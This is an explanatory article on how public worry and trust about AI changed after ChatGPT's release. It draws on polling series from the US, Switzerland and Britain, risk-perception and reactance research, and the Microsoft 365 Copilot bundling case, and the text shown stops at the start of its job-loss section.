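# Why public worry about AI grew after ChatGPT's release: imposition, job loss and identity theft

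## How public opinion of AI changed after ChatGPT was released

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or computer code on request. The best-known example is ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released to the public on 30 November 2022. Similar software already existed, but Teubner, Gerling and Braesemann point out that people could use it only through programming interfaces, and most who did were experts. People could use ChatGPT by typing a question into a web browser. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) report in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* that over 100 million people were using OpenAI's tools within two months of ChatGPT's release.

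In the years after ChatGPT's release, pollsters in several countries found that the public had become more worried about AI or less willing to accept it. Commentators usually explain the change in one of three ways: people resent having AI imposed on them, they expect it to destroy jobs, or they fear that criminals will use it to steal identities. Others blame news coverage and politics. Choosing between these explanations depends largely on when opinion moved and how far, and the polls are mixed on both. On some measures, people grew warmer toward AI after 2023, contrary to the usual account that the public turned against it.

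### Worry, trust and samples

Pollsters ask about both worry and trust, and the two can move separately. They count people as worried if they answer that AI's risks or harms outweigh its promise, however the question is worded. Trust is a willingness to rely on AI, or on the companies and governments that make and use it. An accountant may use a chatbot to draft letters every day and still expect AI to harm the country. Gillespie and colleagues found a similar mixture when they surveyed 47 countries for the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG. In their sample, 54% were wary of trusting AI, yet 72% accepted its use.

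Worry about AI can also be personal (about one's own job or bank account) or societal (about the country or people in general). Many poll questions leave respondents to decide which kind to report. Pollsters can also ask people why they worry, but the reasons people give may not be what changed their views. Someone who cited job losses in 2023, for example, may have been just as worried about them in 2019.

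Most of the evidence on change comes from repeated cross-sections, in which a pollster asks a new sample the same question each time. Comparing the samples shows how opinion changed across the population, but not which people changed their minds. If worry rises from 38% to 52%, 14 people in every 100 could have become worried while nobody calmed down, or 24 could have become worried while 10 calmed down. Only a panel survey, which questions the same people more than once, can distinguish between these cases.

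Polls also differ in how they recruit people. For a probability sample, the pollster picks people at random from nearly the whole population. Anyone can join an opt-in sample, typically by signing up on a website. Such a sample can be large and cheap but very different from the public.

### The American series

Pew Research Center, a research organisation in Washington, has the clearest record of worry about AI. It asks American adults how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel, and they can answer that they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both (Pew Research Center, 2023). *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) gives the results for every year.

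| Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mostly concerned | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Both equally | 45% | 46% | 36% | 38% | 38% | 37% |
| Mostly excited | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |

Nearly all of the change happened between December 2022 and the start of August 2023. The share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose by 14 points over that period, according to Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* (2023). It has stayed within two points of that level since. On net, about ten of the 14 points came from people with mixed feelings and the rest from those who were more excited than concerned. Concern rose both among Americans who had heard a lot about AI and among those who had heard a little.

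Pew Research Center surveyed 11,004 people on 12–18 December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT came out, so the 38% is not strictly a figure from before the release. It works as a baseline only because Pew judged the answers about the same as those of the year before. The release seems to have added little worry in its first two weeks. Over the next seven months, people had time to try the program, read about it, or come across it in products they already used, but the survey dates alone can't show which of these worried them.

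Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" in 2021 and shortened the phrase afterwards, but the large jump in the series came between later surveys, so the change in wording does not explain it. The yearly percentages describe the population at each date and do not follow individuals, so they are best read as a repeated cross-section. This holds even though Pew draws its respondents from a pool called the American Trends Panel, and some members may answer in more than one year. Pew recruits the panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which makes it a probability sample.

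National concern about AI stayed level after 2023, but opinion was still changing within age groups. McClain and Park found that concern among Americans aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% in 2023 to 47% in 2026, while concern among adults under 30 kept rising.

### A poll from just before the release

Pew did not ask the question in the weeks just before ChatGPT's release, but MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government, had a poll under way then. The Harris Poll, a market research firm, surveyed 2,050 American adults online for MITRE on 3–7 November 2022, more than three weeks before the release. According to MITRE's *Public Trust in AI Technology Declines Amid Release of Consumer AI Tools* (2023), 48% agreed, strongly or somewhat, that today's AI technologies are safe and secure, but only 39% agreed when Harris put the same statement to 2,063 adults on 13–17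 July 2023.

MITRE classes this as trust, though strictly it is a belief about the technology, not a willingness to rely on it. Answers to other statements on the list moved in the same direction. The share who thought AI was ready for critical uses in defence and national security fell from 54% to 46%, and the share who thought its main purpose was to assist and empower consumers fell from 71% to 64%. The share who wanted industry to spend more on making AI safe and reliable rose from 70% to 81%. The July poll also covered lost jobs and identity theft, but MITRE published no November figures for either, so its results don't show when those fears arose.

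MITRE asked about five specific concerns in both October 2021 and November 2022, and all five fell between the two polls. Concern that AI would create or spread social bias fell from 73% to 62%, concern about AI running water, power and gas systems from 77% to 63%, and concern about malicious use from 82% to 78%. Americans' worry about AI was therefore not already rising when ChatGPT was released. However, if November 2022 was an unusually calm moment, some of the nine-point fall that followed was a return to normal. Pew's flat result between 2021 and 2022 is evidence against a large dip in concern, but it does not rule out a small one.

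### How big a change has to be

Two random samples will differ a little even when public opinion has not changed. The standard error is the usual measure of this chance variation. For a share *p* in a random sample of *n* people, it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

In MITRE's November poll, *p* is 0.48 and *n* is 2,050, which gives a standard error of 1.10 percentage points. In July, *p* is 0.39 and *n* is 2,063, which gives 1.07 points. The standard error of the difference is √(1.10² + 1.07²), or about 1.5 points. Chance alone produces a gap wider than twice that, roughly 3 points, about one time in twenty. MITRE's gap was 9 points, nearly six standard errors, which chance would produce less than once in ten million tries.

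Worry may have risen slightly between 2025 and 2026, but the latest change in Pew's series, from 50% to 52%, is too small to be reliable evidence of a rise. Pew's September 2025 report rests on 5,023 respondents, and its June 2026 survey had 3,488. The same calculation gives a standard error of 1.1 points for the difference, so the change would have to exceed about 2.2 points to pass the usual test. The true error is probably larger, because Pew weights its respondents to match the population, and weighting generally adds error that the textbook formula leaves out. Pew also rounds to whole numbers, so the change before rounding could be anything from just over one point to just under three. The 14-point jump of 2023 was about twenty standard errors.

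These calculations assume that the pollster drew people at random. MITRE's figures come from an online omnibus, a survey that carries several clients' questions at once, and MITRE reports neither random recruitment nor a margin of error. For an opt-in sample, the formula still estimates how much results would vary between groups of volunteers. It does not measure how far the volunteers differ from everyone else, and increasing *n* does not correct for that difference.

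Opt-in polls can give very different results from polls of randomly recruited panels. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, left opt-in polls out of a comparison on the website Our World in Data and gave an example of why. One such poll suggested that a fifth of American adults under 30 believed the Holocaust was a myth. Pew put the same question to its own randomly recruited panel, and only 3% agreed. An error of 17 points would be larger than the 9 points MITRE reported.

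Still, MITRE's result is a change over time, and a constant bias would not affect its size. If people who answer online surveys were always five points more likely than the public to call AI safe, the true figures would be 43% and 34%, and the fall would still be nine points. For bias to explain the whole fall, it would have to shift by about nine points in eight months, for instance because a different sort of person began to fill in Harris's surveys. That could happen, but Pew, which recruits its respondents at random, found a large move in the same direction over almost the same months. This is the main reason to believe MITRE's result.

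### Switzerland before and after

Findings from one country may not apply elsewhere, so a Swiss study by Baumann, Urman and colleagues (2025), *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, is valuable. They ran the same questionnaire twice, with 1,514 respondents in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023. The polling firm gfs Bern filled quotas for age, gender and language region, and also weighted the answers by education and political orientation. Baumann and colleagues excluded anyone who failed an attention check.

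The survey concerned decisions that an AI system might make about people or information. There were seven:

- identifying fake news on a social network
- setting the premium for liability insurance
- granting a loan
- making a medical diagnosis
- choosing whom to interview for a job
- stopping a patient's therapy
- releasing a prisoner

For each decision, respondents rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it would be for an AI to make it. They then chose who should decide: a human alone, a human with advice from an AI, an AI with a human checking, or an AI alone. Averaged over all seven decisions, the answers shifted as follows.

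| Answer | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not acceptable at all | 24% | 30% |
| Rather unacceptable | 23% | 22% |
| Neutral | 15% | 16% |
| Rather acceptable | 23% | 21% |
| Definitely acceptable | 13% | 10% |
| Human only | 18% | 26% |
| Human decides, AI advises | 42% | 41% |
| AI decides, human checks | 30% | 26% |
| AI only | 8% | 7% |

On both scales, it was the strongest opposition that grew. Outright refusal rose by six points, while mild objection did not grow. But about two thirds of the Swiss still wanted humans and AI to share these decisions in 2023, and few had ever wanted AI to make them alone.

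In the caption to their chart of the test results, Baumann and colleagues report that average acceptance fell by a statistically significant amount for four decisions, but in their text they report five. Four is the better figure because the caption accompanies the test results. The demand for human control rose for five decisions, and the text probably gives that number by mistake.

None of the seven decisions in the Swiss surveys involves a chatbot. Before answering, respondents read a definition of AI whose examples were digital assistants such as Siri, self-driving cars, shopping recommendations, robots, content moderation and facial recognition. Generative AI was not among the examples in either survey. People still became less willing to let AI set an insurance premium after ChatGPT became famous. Either their unease about generative AI spread to other kinds of AI, or by 2023 they understood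 the word "AI" differently despite the definition they had read. Baumann and colleagues raise the second possibility, which applies equally to Pew's results. Americans who told Pew they were concerned about AI in daily life may have been thinking of voice assistants in 2021 and ChatGPT in 2023.

The shift was also uneven within the country. Average acceptance of AI for medical diagnosis started at 2.75 out of 5 among French speakers and 2.76 among German speakers. By 2023 it had dropped to 2.33 among French speakers and 2.63 among German speakers, though the German speakers' decline was too small to count as a clear change. Acceptance also fell further among people without higher education. For diagnosis, it went from 2.68 to 2.40 among those with only general schooling and barely changed among university graduates. ChatGPT became available to all these groups on the same day, so the technology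 alone does not easily explain the differences between them.

Seventeen months is a long gap between surveys, and Baumann and colleagues claim only an association between the arrival of generative AI and the fall in acceptance. After the 2022 survey, whose results looked surprisingly positive, one of them, Markus Christen, told the Swiss news site inside-it.ch that ChatGPT might well change some of the figures. The University of Zurich has not published a repeat of the seven questions since the second survey. Its separate long-term study of internet use, summarised in *Generative AI is Taking Over Everyday Life in Switzerland* (2025), found that most of the population was concerned about AI in 2025, but it asked different questions, so that figure does not extend the trend.

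### The measures that improved

Pew's series shows a rise followed by a plateau. Since 2023, the American polling company Gallup and Bentley University have asked a comparable question about whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of each. The share of Americans who chose more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that it then rose to 39%. The 2026 sample had 3,270 people, so the eight-point rise would easily pass the standard-error test even if the 2025 sample had only 1,000.

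Gallup's series starts too late to capture the initial jump in worry, but it provides evidence that worry can subside. Fewer Americans thought AI harmful on balance in 2025 than in 2023, although far more people were using tools like ChatGPT. Any claim that AI becomes more alarming simply as it spreads must account for this fall. The share of Americans who trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly rose for two years to 31% in 2025. It then slipped to 27%, which was still higher than in 2023 or 2024, even though worry had returned to its old level.

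The strongest evidence of improvement comes from Edelman, a public relations firm that asks people to rate their trust in AI on a nine-point scale and counts the top four points as trust. Its *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025) reports that trust rose between November 2023 and October 2025 in all five countries polled: from 53% to 67% in Brazil, 78% to 87% in China, 33% to 39% in Germany, 26% to 36% in Britain and 30% to 32% in the United States. With samples of 1,000 per country, chance could easily explain the American change but not the other four. The levels should be treated with caution because the samples were recruited online using quotas and, Edelman warns, skew young, urban and well-off where fewer people have internet access. Even so, it is hard to attribute a 10-point rise in Britain to these sampling problems.

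Gillespie and colleagues appear to have found the opposite. They surveyed people in 17 countries in late 2022, just before ChatGPT's release, and surveyed new, independent samples in the same countries between November 2024 and January 2025. According to the summary released with their results, people in those countries had become less trusting of AI and more worried about it. The 17 countries include all five of Edelman's.

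The different starting dates probably explain much of the difference between the two. Edelman's comparison begins in November 2023, after the drop that Pew, MITRE and the Swiss study had all recorded by that summer. Gillespie and colleagues begin before it. If trust fell steeply in 2023 and then partly recovered, Edelman would find a rise and Gillespie and colleagues a fall, and both would be right. This is an inference, because nobody asked the same question in all 17 countries in 2022, 2023 and 2025, and the combined result may not hold in every country. But the American surveys fit this explanation.

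People can trust AI more without being enthusiastic about it. In the same Edelman poll, 49% of Americans said they rejected the growing use of AI and 17% said they embraced it. In Britain, 46% rejected it and 18% embraced it. Brazil and China were the only countries polled where more people embraced it than rejected it.

### Why the levels disagree

In 2026, Gallup found in May that 39% of Americans were worried about AI, and Pew found in June that 52% were. Both organisations recruit respondents at random, and they asked within two months of each other, so most of the 13-point difference probably comes from the questions. Gallup's middle answer, equal amounts of harm and good, drew 52% of respondents, while Pew's middle answer drew 37%.

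Roser compared five American probability surveys from 2026 and found that, despite differences in wording, more people were negative than positive about AI in every one. The negative share varied widely, however. In a telephone poll by Quinnipiac University in March, 55% expected AI to do more harm and 34% expected it to do more good. In an October survey by the polling firm Ipsos, whose answer scale included extremes, 17% called AI extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. Roser also calculated that worried Americans outnumbered enthusiastic ones by about two to one in Pew's 2021 survey and by more than five to one in 2026.

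Poll results should be compared only with earlier results from the same series. Because the questions differ, Gallup's 39% doesn't show that opinion has stayed the same since Pew's 38% in 2022, and Quinnipiac's 55% doesn't show a surge since then.

### What an explanation has to fit

Worry about AI in the United States was flat or falling until the end of 2022, then rose steeply within about seven months. Acceptance of AI in Switzerland fell over a longer period that includes those months. From 2023 to 2025, worry levelled off on Pew's measure and fell on Gallup's, while trust in AI rose in most of the countries Edelman polled. In 2026, worry rose again on Gallup's measure, enough to cancel the earlier fall, while the change on Pew's was small enough that it might be due to chance.

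None of these national series shows worry rising steadily across the whole period. A steady rise would be expected if the cause had grown from year to year, as the number of people using generative AI did.

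## The view that people resent AI being imposed on them

One explanation for the rise in worry is that people feel AI has been imposed on them, meaning that they did not choose it and cannot refuse it. Software companies added it to existing products, employers told staff to work with it, and developers built data centres for it near people's homes. On this view, much of the hostility comes from how AI arrived, and people might have welcomed the same software if they had sought it out themselves.

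Edelman, the public relations firm that found trust in AI rising after 2023, gave this explanation in its October 2025 poll. It headed one page "Don't Force It" and advised companies to let people discover what AI is good for through their own experience and their peers, because people don't want to hear it from the top. Edelman's business is helping companies win people over, and it assumes here that wider use of AI is the goal.

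Kate Devlin, who chairs the Digital Futures Institute at King's College London, argues in the university's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) that people need meaningful ways to consent to AI. They should be able to choose when an organisation uses it and how it interacts with them, and to opt out where it matters. By this standard, a company that followed Edelman's advice and introduced its assistant slowly and politely would still be imposing AI on its customers if they couldn't turn it off.

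### Risks that people choose

Researchers had reasons to expect this resentment long before ChatGPT. In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an American engineer with a background in nuclear power, published *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* in *Science*. Starr wanted to know how much danger a society will accept in return for a technology's benefits. Starr used accident records rather than asking people, on the assumption that society had reached an acceptable balance by trial and error. Economists call this method revealed preference. Starr measured risk as the chance of death per hour of exposure, and benefit in dollars, as either what people spent on an activity or what it added to their income.

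People seemed to accept about 1,000 times as much risk from voluntary activities, such as hunting and skiing, as from those they had little say in, such as the electricity supply. The risk they accepted also grew with roughly the cube of the benefit. So if two technologies are equally dangerous and people chose only one of them, the other must offer about ten times the benefit to be accepted, because ten cubed is 1,000. Applied loosely to AI, this means that a chatbot that turns up in someone's email has to be far more useful than one they open on purpose before they will put up with it, even if both are the same program with the same faults.

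The figure of ten is unreliable. Harry Otway and J. J. Cohen reworked Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on the methods they used. Accident records also show only which dangers people have put up with, and people may have done so because they didn't know about a danger or had no alternative.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and colleagues therefore asked people directly. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judged the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies, from nuclear power to power mowers, and what level of risk would be acceptable for each. They also rated the risks on nine characteristics, including whether people run them voluntarily. The respondents thought many of the current risks were too high, which undermines Starr's assumption that society had already found a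 balance it accepted. They set higher acceptable levels of risk for voluntary activities, but they made similar allowances for risks that were familiar, controllable or well understood.

Slovic's review *Perception of Risk* (1987), also in *Science*, grouped a longer list of such characteristics by which ones tend to occur together. One group, which Slovic called dread, covers hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. Another covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to do damage and poorly understood. Dread better predicted how risky laypeople judged a hazard to be and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Because voluntariness falls into the dread group, it is hard to say how much it matters on its own. For example, people living near a nuclear plant didn't choose the risk and also fear a disaster that could kill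 thousands, while skiers choose a risk that rarely kills more than one of them at a time.

This weakens the imposition argument without refuting it. If people dread AI partly because they had no say in it, giving them a say should help a little, but it would do nothing for someone whose main fear is a catastrophe. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% chose "too fast" in an October poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research. That is a complaint about control, but people can think AI is moving too fast without having been made to use it.

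### Losing a choice

Unlike Starr's argument, Jack Brehm's theory of reactance, set out in *A Theory of Psychological Reactance* (1966), does not depend on AI being dangerous or looking dangerous. Brehm, an American psychologist, argued that when somebody takes away a freedom people believe they have, or threatens to, they feel an urge to get it back. They want the lost option more, think less of whatever replaced it, and may turn hostile toward the person responsible. The urge grows with the importance of the freedom and the size of the threat.

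In one experiment from the same period, Brehm and colleagues had students rate some records and promised that they could choose one to keep. The researchers then announced that one record was no longer available. These students tended to rate the missing record higher than they had at first. Students who had expected the experimenters to pick for them did not, because they had lost no choice.

Given that condition, reactance to AI should be strong among people who remember using a search engine or word processor without AI and want that version back. It should be weak among people who never used the older product, and in decisions where people never had a say, such as how an insurer sets a premium.

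People may also stop resisting once they think a change is certain. Kristin Laurin, Aaron Kay and Gavan Fitzsimons tested this in *Reactance Versus Rationalization* (2012). Their participants read that experts favoured lower speed limits in cities. Those told that the new limits would definitely come in supported them more than a comparison group did, while those told that the change might still fail supported them less. If the same holds for AI, a company that offers a hard-to-find opt-out may provoke more resentment than one that offers none. This weakens reactance as an argument for consent, since the theory predicts how people feel, not how companies ought to treat them.

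### Where people meet AI they did not ask for

Companies began imposing AI on users early, in a small way. In April 2023 Snapchat, a messaging app popular with teenagers, pinned a chatbot called My AI to the top of users' chat lists, and at first only paying subscribers could remove it. Google started putting AI-written summaries above ordinary search results in the United States in May 2024. Apple switched on its AI features by default on compatible iPhones in early 2025, though owners could switch them off. Meta put its assistant into WhatsApp in the United States and several other countries in 2024 and in Europe in March 2025. Italy's competition authority opened an investigation that July. Lahiri's report for the broadcaster Euronews, *AI has failed to win people's trust*, adds televisions, video platforms, music and schoolwork to the list.

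In *Competition and Consumer Policy in Digital Markets* (2026), a note published by the OECD, the Australian government warns that a large platform may shut out rivals by tying its generative AI to a service it already dominates, such as a search engine, a messaging platform or a phone's operating system. The government's concern is competition, but tying also annoys users, who can't easily leave the service and so take the AI that comes with it.

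The pressure to use AI is more direct at work. Tobi Lütke, the chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, told staff in April 2025 that using AI was now a basic expectation of everyone there. According to Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, 44% of employed Americans used AI for work in the summer of 2026, and 31% said their job required it. If everyone in the 31% is also in the 44%, about seven in ten Americans who use AI at work are required to. This doesn't show that they resent the requirement, since jobs have always required tools. The figures are also less reliable than Pew's because Rutgers surveyed 5,154 adults from an online opt-in source, though it used quotas and weights to match the population.

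People have even less say when an organisation uses AI to judge them. The same survey asked about hiring, loans, college admission, parole and priority for a medical procedure. For each, fewer than one in ten would let AI make the final decision without human supervision, and between 45% and 54% said it should play no part at all. More would accept AI as an assistant, with 34% accepting it in hiring and 26% in parole. About three quarters wanted employers, companies and schools to disclose when AI evaluates people or makes decisions about them, and fewer than 6% disagreed with any of those demands.

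Anyone applying for a loan or a job is in the involuntary position Starr described, since someone else picks the method and loses little if it goes wrong. But this attitude can't explain a rise in worry, because people already held it before ChatGPT's release. In Baumann and colleagues' Swiss survey of early 2022, people wanted AI to decide alone in only 8% of answers. The respondents may also think that AI makes these decisions badly, in which case they would object even if they had a choice.

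Data centres are the most physical form of imposition. Lahiri reports that plans for new ones have met strong opposition across the United States, even where developers guarantee jobs, and attributes much of it to people seeing no clear benefit for themselves. Starr's formula would predict this, since neighbours who get almost no benefit will accept almost no risk. Candidates of both parties in the November 2026 elections campaigned on utility bills that they blamed on data centres, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). But someone can oppose a data centre over electricity prices without objecting to AI, and might object just as much to a warehouse. Opposition to data centres is therefore poor evidence of what people think about AI, unless a survey asks the same people about both.

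### Microsoft 365 and Copilot

The best-documented case of bundling concerns Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot, its generative AI assistant, to the Personal and Family plans in Australia and announced higher prices, which existing customers would pay when they next renewed. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), which enforces the country's consumer law, reports in *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians* that the annual Personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 and the Family plan from A$139 to A$179.

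About 2.7 million customers had set their subscriptions to renew automatically. The ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), which it filed to open its court case, describes two emails that Microsoft sent them. In the first, at least 30 days before renewal, Microsoft announced the new price and said that customers who continued would keep their storage, their security features and "AI-powered features". In the second, seven days before renewal, it said it would charge the new price unless they cancelled.

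Neither email mentioned that Microsoft also offered "Classic" versions of both plans, which kept the old features and price and left out Copilot. To find them, a customer had to open the subscriptions page, choose "Cancel subscription" and go on to the next screen. The regulator learned how the Classic plans worked partly through reports from customers who had come across them this way.

In a Federal Court case filed on 27 October 2025, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft deliberately hid its Classic plans so that more people would take up Copilot, "which Microsoft US knew many consumers were sceptical of". If the ACCC can prove this, it will show that Microsoft hid the option without Copilot because it expected people to choose it.

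Microsoft responded quickly. iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* quotes the company as saying "we could have been clearer about the availability of a non-AI enabled offering". Microsoft emailed customers an apology and offered refunds to eligible subscribers who moved to Classic. The law firm Maddocks' *Hidden Choices* (2025) explains that the offer ran until 31 December 2025 and was not a settlement. The ACCC continued to seek penalties and compensation.

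Microsoft accepts that neither its blog post nor its emails mentioned the Classic plans. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices?* (2026) sets out its defence. Microsoft says that people who subscribe to software are paying for it to keep changing, so adding Copilot needed no separate consent. It calls the Classic plan a "retention offer", a temporary deal for customers who are leaving, which would get no further AI features and would eventually end. It also says that the emails told customers how to manage or cancel their subscriptions, and that a blog post of January 2025 did mention Classic. Maddocks doubts these arguments will succeed, because a company that lists customers' choices but omits the cheapest may mislead them even if it mentions that option elsewhere.

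The court had not ruled when Maddocks wrote in July 2026, and no later judgment appears to have been published. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority opened its own investigation on 27 July 2026 and says in *Microsoft* (2026) that it has made no finding. In Britain the annual Personal plan costs £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 without. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Microsoft moved customers to the more expensive plan at renewal unless they opted out.

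The case fits Brehm's theory closely. Customers had a product they liked at a price they knew, and Microsoft appeared to take it away. But we can't tell from it how many of them objected to the AI, because Microsoft raised the price at the same time. The ACCC says that customers might have switched to save money, because they did not want AI, or for both reasons. Microsoft presumably knows how many took the refund, but iTnews reported at the time that the number was not public. Even that number would mix the two motives, since everyone who gave up Copilot also got money back. Offering the same plan at the same price, with or without Copilot, would have separated them, but Microsoft did not do this.

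### Who says they feel forced

In October 2025, Edelman polled about 1,000 people per country on how far they agreed that generative AI was being forced on them, like it or not. It counted the top four points on a nine-point scale as agreement, as it did for trust. It then compared people who trusted AI with people who distrusted it, leaving out those at the midpoint of the trust scale.

| Country | Distrusters who feel forced | Trusters who feel forced | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
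| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain | 71% | 45% | 26 | 3.0 |
| United States | 67% | 48% | 19 | 2.2 |
| Germany | 57% | 44% | 13 | 1.7 |
| Brazil | 51% | 49% | 2 | 1.1 |
| China | too few to report | 85% | – | – |

Edelman did not publish the last column, which is calculated from its percentages. Among American distrusters, 67% agreed and 33% did not, so the odds of agreeing were 2.03. Among trusters, 48% agreed and 52% did not, so the odds were 0.92. Dividing 2.03 by 0.92 gives a ratio of 2.2. A ratio of 1 would mean that trusters and distrusters were equally likely to feel forced.

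The gaps in Britain, the United States and Germany are too large for chance to explain easily. Edelman did not publish the number of distrusters in each country, but it dropped China for having fewer than 100, so the other countries presumably had at least that many. Even with only 100 distrusters and about 390 trusters in Germany, the 13-point gap there would be more than twice its standard error of 5.6 points. In Brazil, where two thirds of people trust AI, the standard error is at least 3.4 points, so the two-point gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

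Many people who trust AI also feel that it is being forced on them. In the United States and Britain, nearly half of those who trust AI feel this way. In China, 87% of respondents trusted AI and 85% of that group felt it was being forced on them, so about three quarters of all Chinese respondents both trusted AI and felt they had no choice about it. Only 10% of Chinese respondents rejected the growing use of AI.

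Some of the Chinese agreement may come from the way the survey worked. People in some countries are more inclined to agree with a pollster's statements, and Edelman's Chinese respondents gave very high ratings to almost everything, including chief executives' honesty about AI. The Chinese wording may also have sounded like a neutral remark that AI is unavoidable. But the Brazilian figures look less extreme and show the same pattern. Half of Brazilians on both sides felt forced, and that feeling seems to have made no difference to whether they trusted AI.

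Feeling that AI is being forced on them does not reliably turn people against it. The feeling is associated with distrust in the three countries where many people were already wary. Perhaps people mind having no choice only when they already doubt that AI is good for them. That would fit Starr, whose respondents in effect weighed risk against benefit, and it would mean that imposition worsens existing worry but creates little new worry.

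### Whether imposition causes distrust

In Edelman's figures, Americans who distrust AI have 2.2 times the odds of feeling forced. An odds ratio is the same in both directions, so Americans who feel forced also have 2.2 times the odds of distrusting AI. The figures therefore fit equally well with the claim that imposition causes distrust and the claim that distrust makes people feel imposed upon.

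The second claim is quite plausible. If a company adds an AI assistant to a program that two colleagues use, the one who likes AI might think of it as an update, while the one who already distrusts AI might think of it as an intrusion. Only the latter would tell a pollster that AI was forced on them, even though the company did the same thing to both.

Expecting to lose out from AI might also produce both feelings, since it gives people good reason to distrust AI and to feel that others are pushing it on them. In the same poll, Edelman asked whether "people like me" would be left behind by generative AI or gain from it. In Britain, 71% of people on low incomes expected to be left behind, against 38% of people on high incomes. In the United States, it was 65% against 47%. Edelman did not publish the imposition answers by income, so nobody outside the firm can check how much of the gap would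 remain among people who earn about the same.

A panel survey could help separate these possibilities. If people who felt forced one year were more likely to lose trust by the next than people who started with the same trust but didn't feel forced, that would favour imposition as a cause. Nobody appears to have published such a survey. There doesn't seem to be a repeated cross-section either, because Edelman has published results for its statement for one date only, so we can't tell from its figures whether more people feel forced now than in 2023.

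An experiment would be better evidence still. The closest one is by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). They paid people to forecast students' test scores and let them choose between their own forecasts and those of a statistical model. People were much more willing to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even if only slightly. But this was a forecasting model in a short paid task, and the experimenters measured whether people used it, not whether they worried about AI. No published experiment seems to have given a random half of a product's users a visible way to turn generative AI off and then compared their worry with that of the other half. Such an experiment is technically feasible, since software companies routinely test buttons on random groups of users.

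### Refusing AI and avoiding it

King's College London reports that 42% of adults in a June 2026 survey deliberately limit how much AI they use, but 70% thought it would be difficult or impossible to avoid exposure to AI even if they wanted to. The British polling firm Deltapoll surveyed 2,055 adults on 12–15 June for *AI: the growing UK pushback* (Devlin, Stilgoe and colleagues, 2026), which King's published with the research programme Responsible AI UK.

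These figures are compatible because people can be exposed to AI without choosing to use it. A person can decline to open a chatbot, but can't stop an employer from running their application through one. Devlin's case for consent relies on the 70% and is a strong argument for giving people a choice. It explains worry less well, because respondents were asked whether they could avoid AI, and those who never wanted to avoid it could also answer that they couldn't.

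The reasons people gave for limiting their use of AI only modestly support the imposition argument. The most common, at 29%, was concern about data privacy, security and compliance, which people could also have about a tool they chose themselves. The next, at 22%, was a preference for their current way of working. Reactance theory would predict this preference, though habit could also explain it.

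Young people's attitudes also complicate this view. Devlin and colleagues found that Generation Z, born roughly between the late 1990s and the early 2010s, were more likely than older people to use AI regularly, to limit their use of it and to think its risks outweigh its benefits. They were also overwhelmingly confident that they could use it. Companies have hardly pushed them into an unfamiliar technology, though some may feel that school or work leaves them no alternative.

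### Imposition over time

Worry about AI mostly did not grow as companies imposed it on more people, which counts against imposition as the cause. American concern jumped 14 points between December 2022 and August 2023, when, apart from a few early cases like Snapchat's, companies had not yet put generative AI into the products most people use. Google's search summaries, Apple's default settings and the addition of Copilot to home subscriptions all came later, while Pew's measure of concern stayed flat. In Britain, Microsoft began moving subscribers to the Copilot plans in 2025, yet Edelman found trust in AI ten points higher that October than two years before.

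Worry about AI grew a little in Britain. King's College London reports that the share of adults who think AI has more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who see more benefits than risks fell from 38% to 34%. If the earlier poll was about the same size as the later one, a four-point change is probably real, but it is small for a period in which companies added AI to so many everyday products.

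The best evidence for the imposition view is a rise in anger about AI. Brehm's theory predicts resentment, and later psychologists, notably James Dillard and Lijiang Shen in 2005, have measured reactance partly by how angry people feel. Rutgers found that the share of Americans who say AI makes them angry rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in the summer of 2026. During that time, companies bundled AI heavily into their products and pressure to use it at work grew. The two samples had about 4,800 and 5,200 people, so the 11-point rise is too large to be due to chance, although both samples were opt-in.

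Reactance should make people angry at the companies responsible. Lahiri cites a poll by CNBC and Generation Lab in which most of the 1,088 respondents distrusted each of nine AI industry leaders to act responsibly. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, did best, with 65% distrusting him. If people distrusted the industry because of bundling, he might have done worse, since Microsoft's is the best-documented case of it, although few respondents had probably heard of the Australian lawsuit. Rutgers measured anger about AI, but its summary gives no reasons for it, and by 2026 angry Americans could also have been thinking of their jobs.

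## The view that people fear losing their jobs

On this view, many office workers tried ChatGPT on the work they did for a living and were alarmed by the results. Someone who writes reports, fixes code or draws illustrations can type a request into a chatbot and get a passable version of a day's output in a few minutes. Factory robots also replaced workers, but few office workers had direct experience of them.

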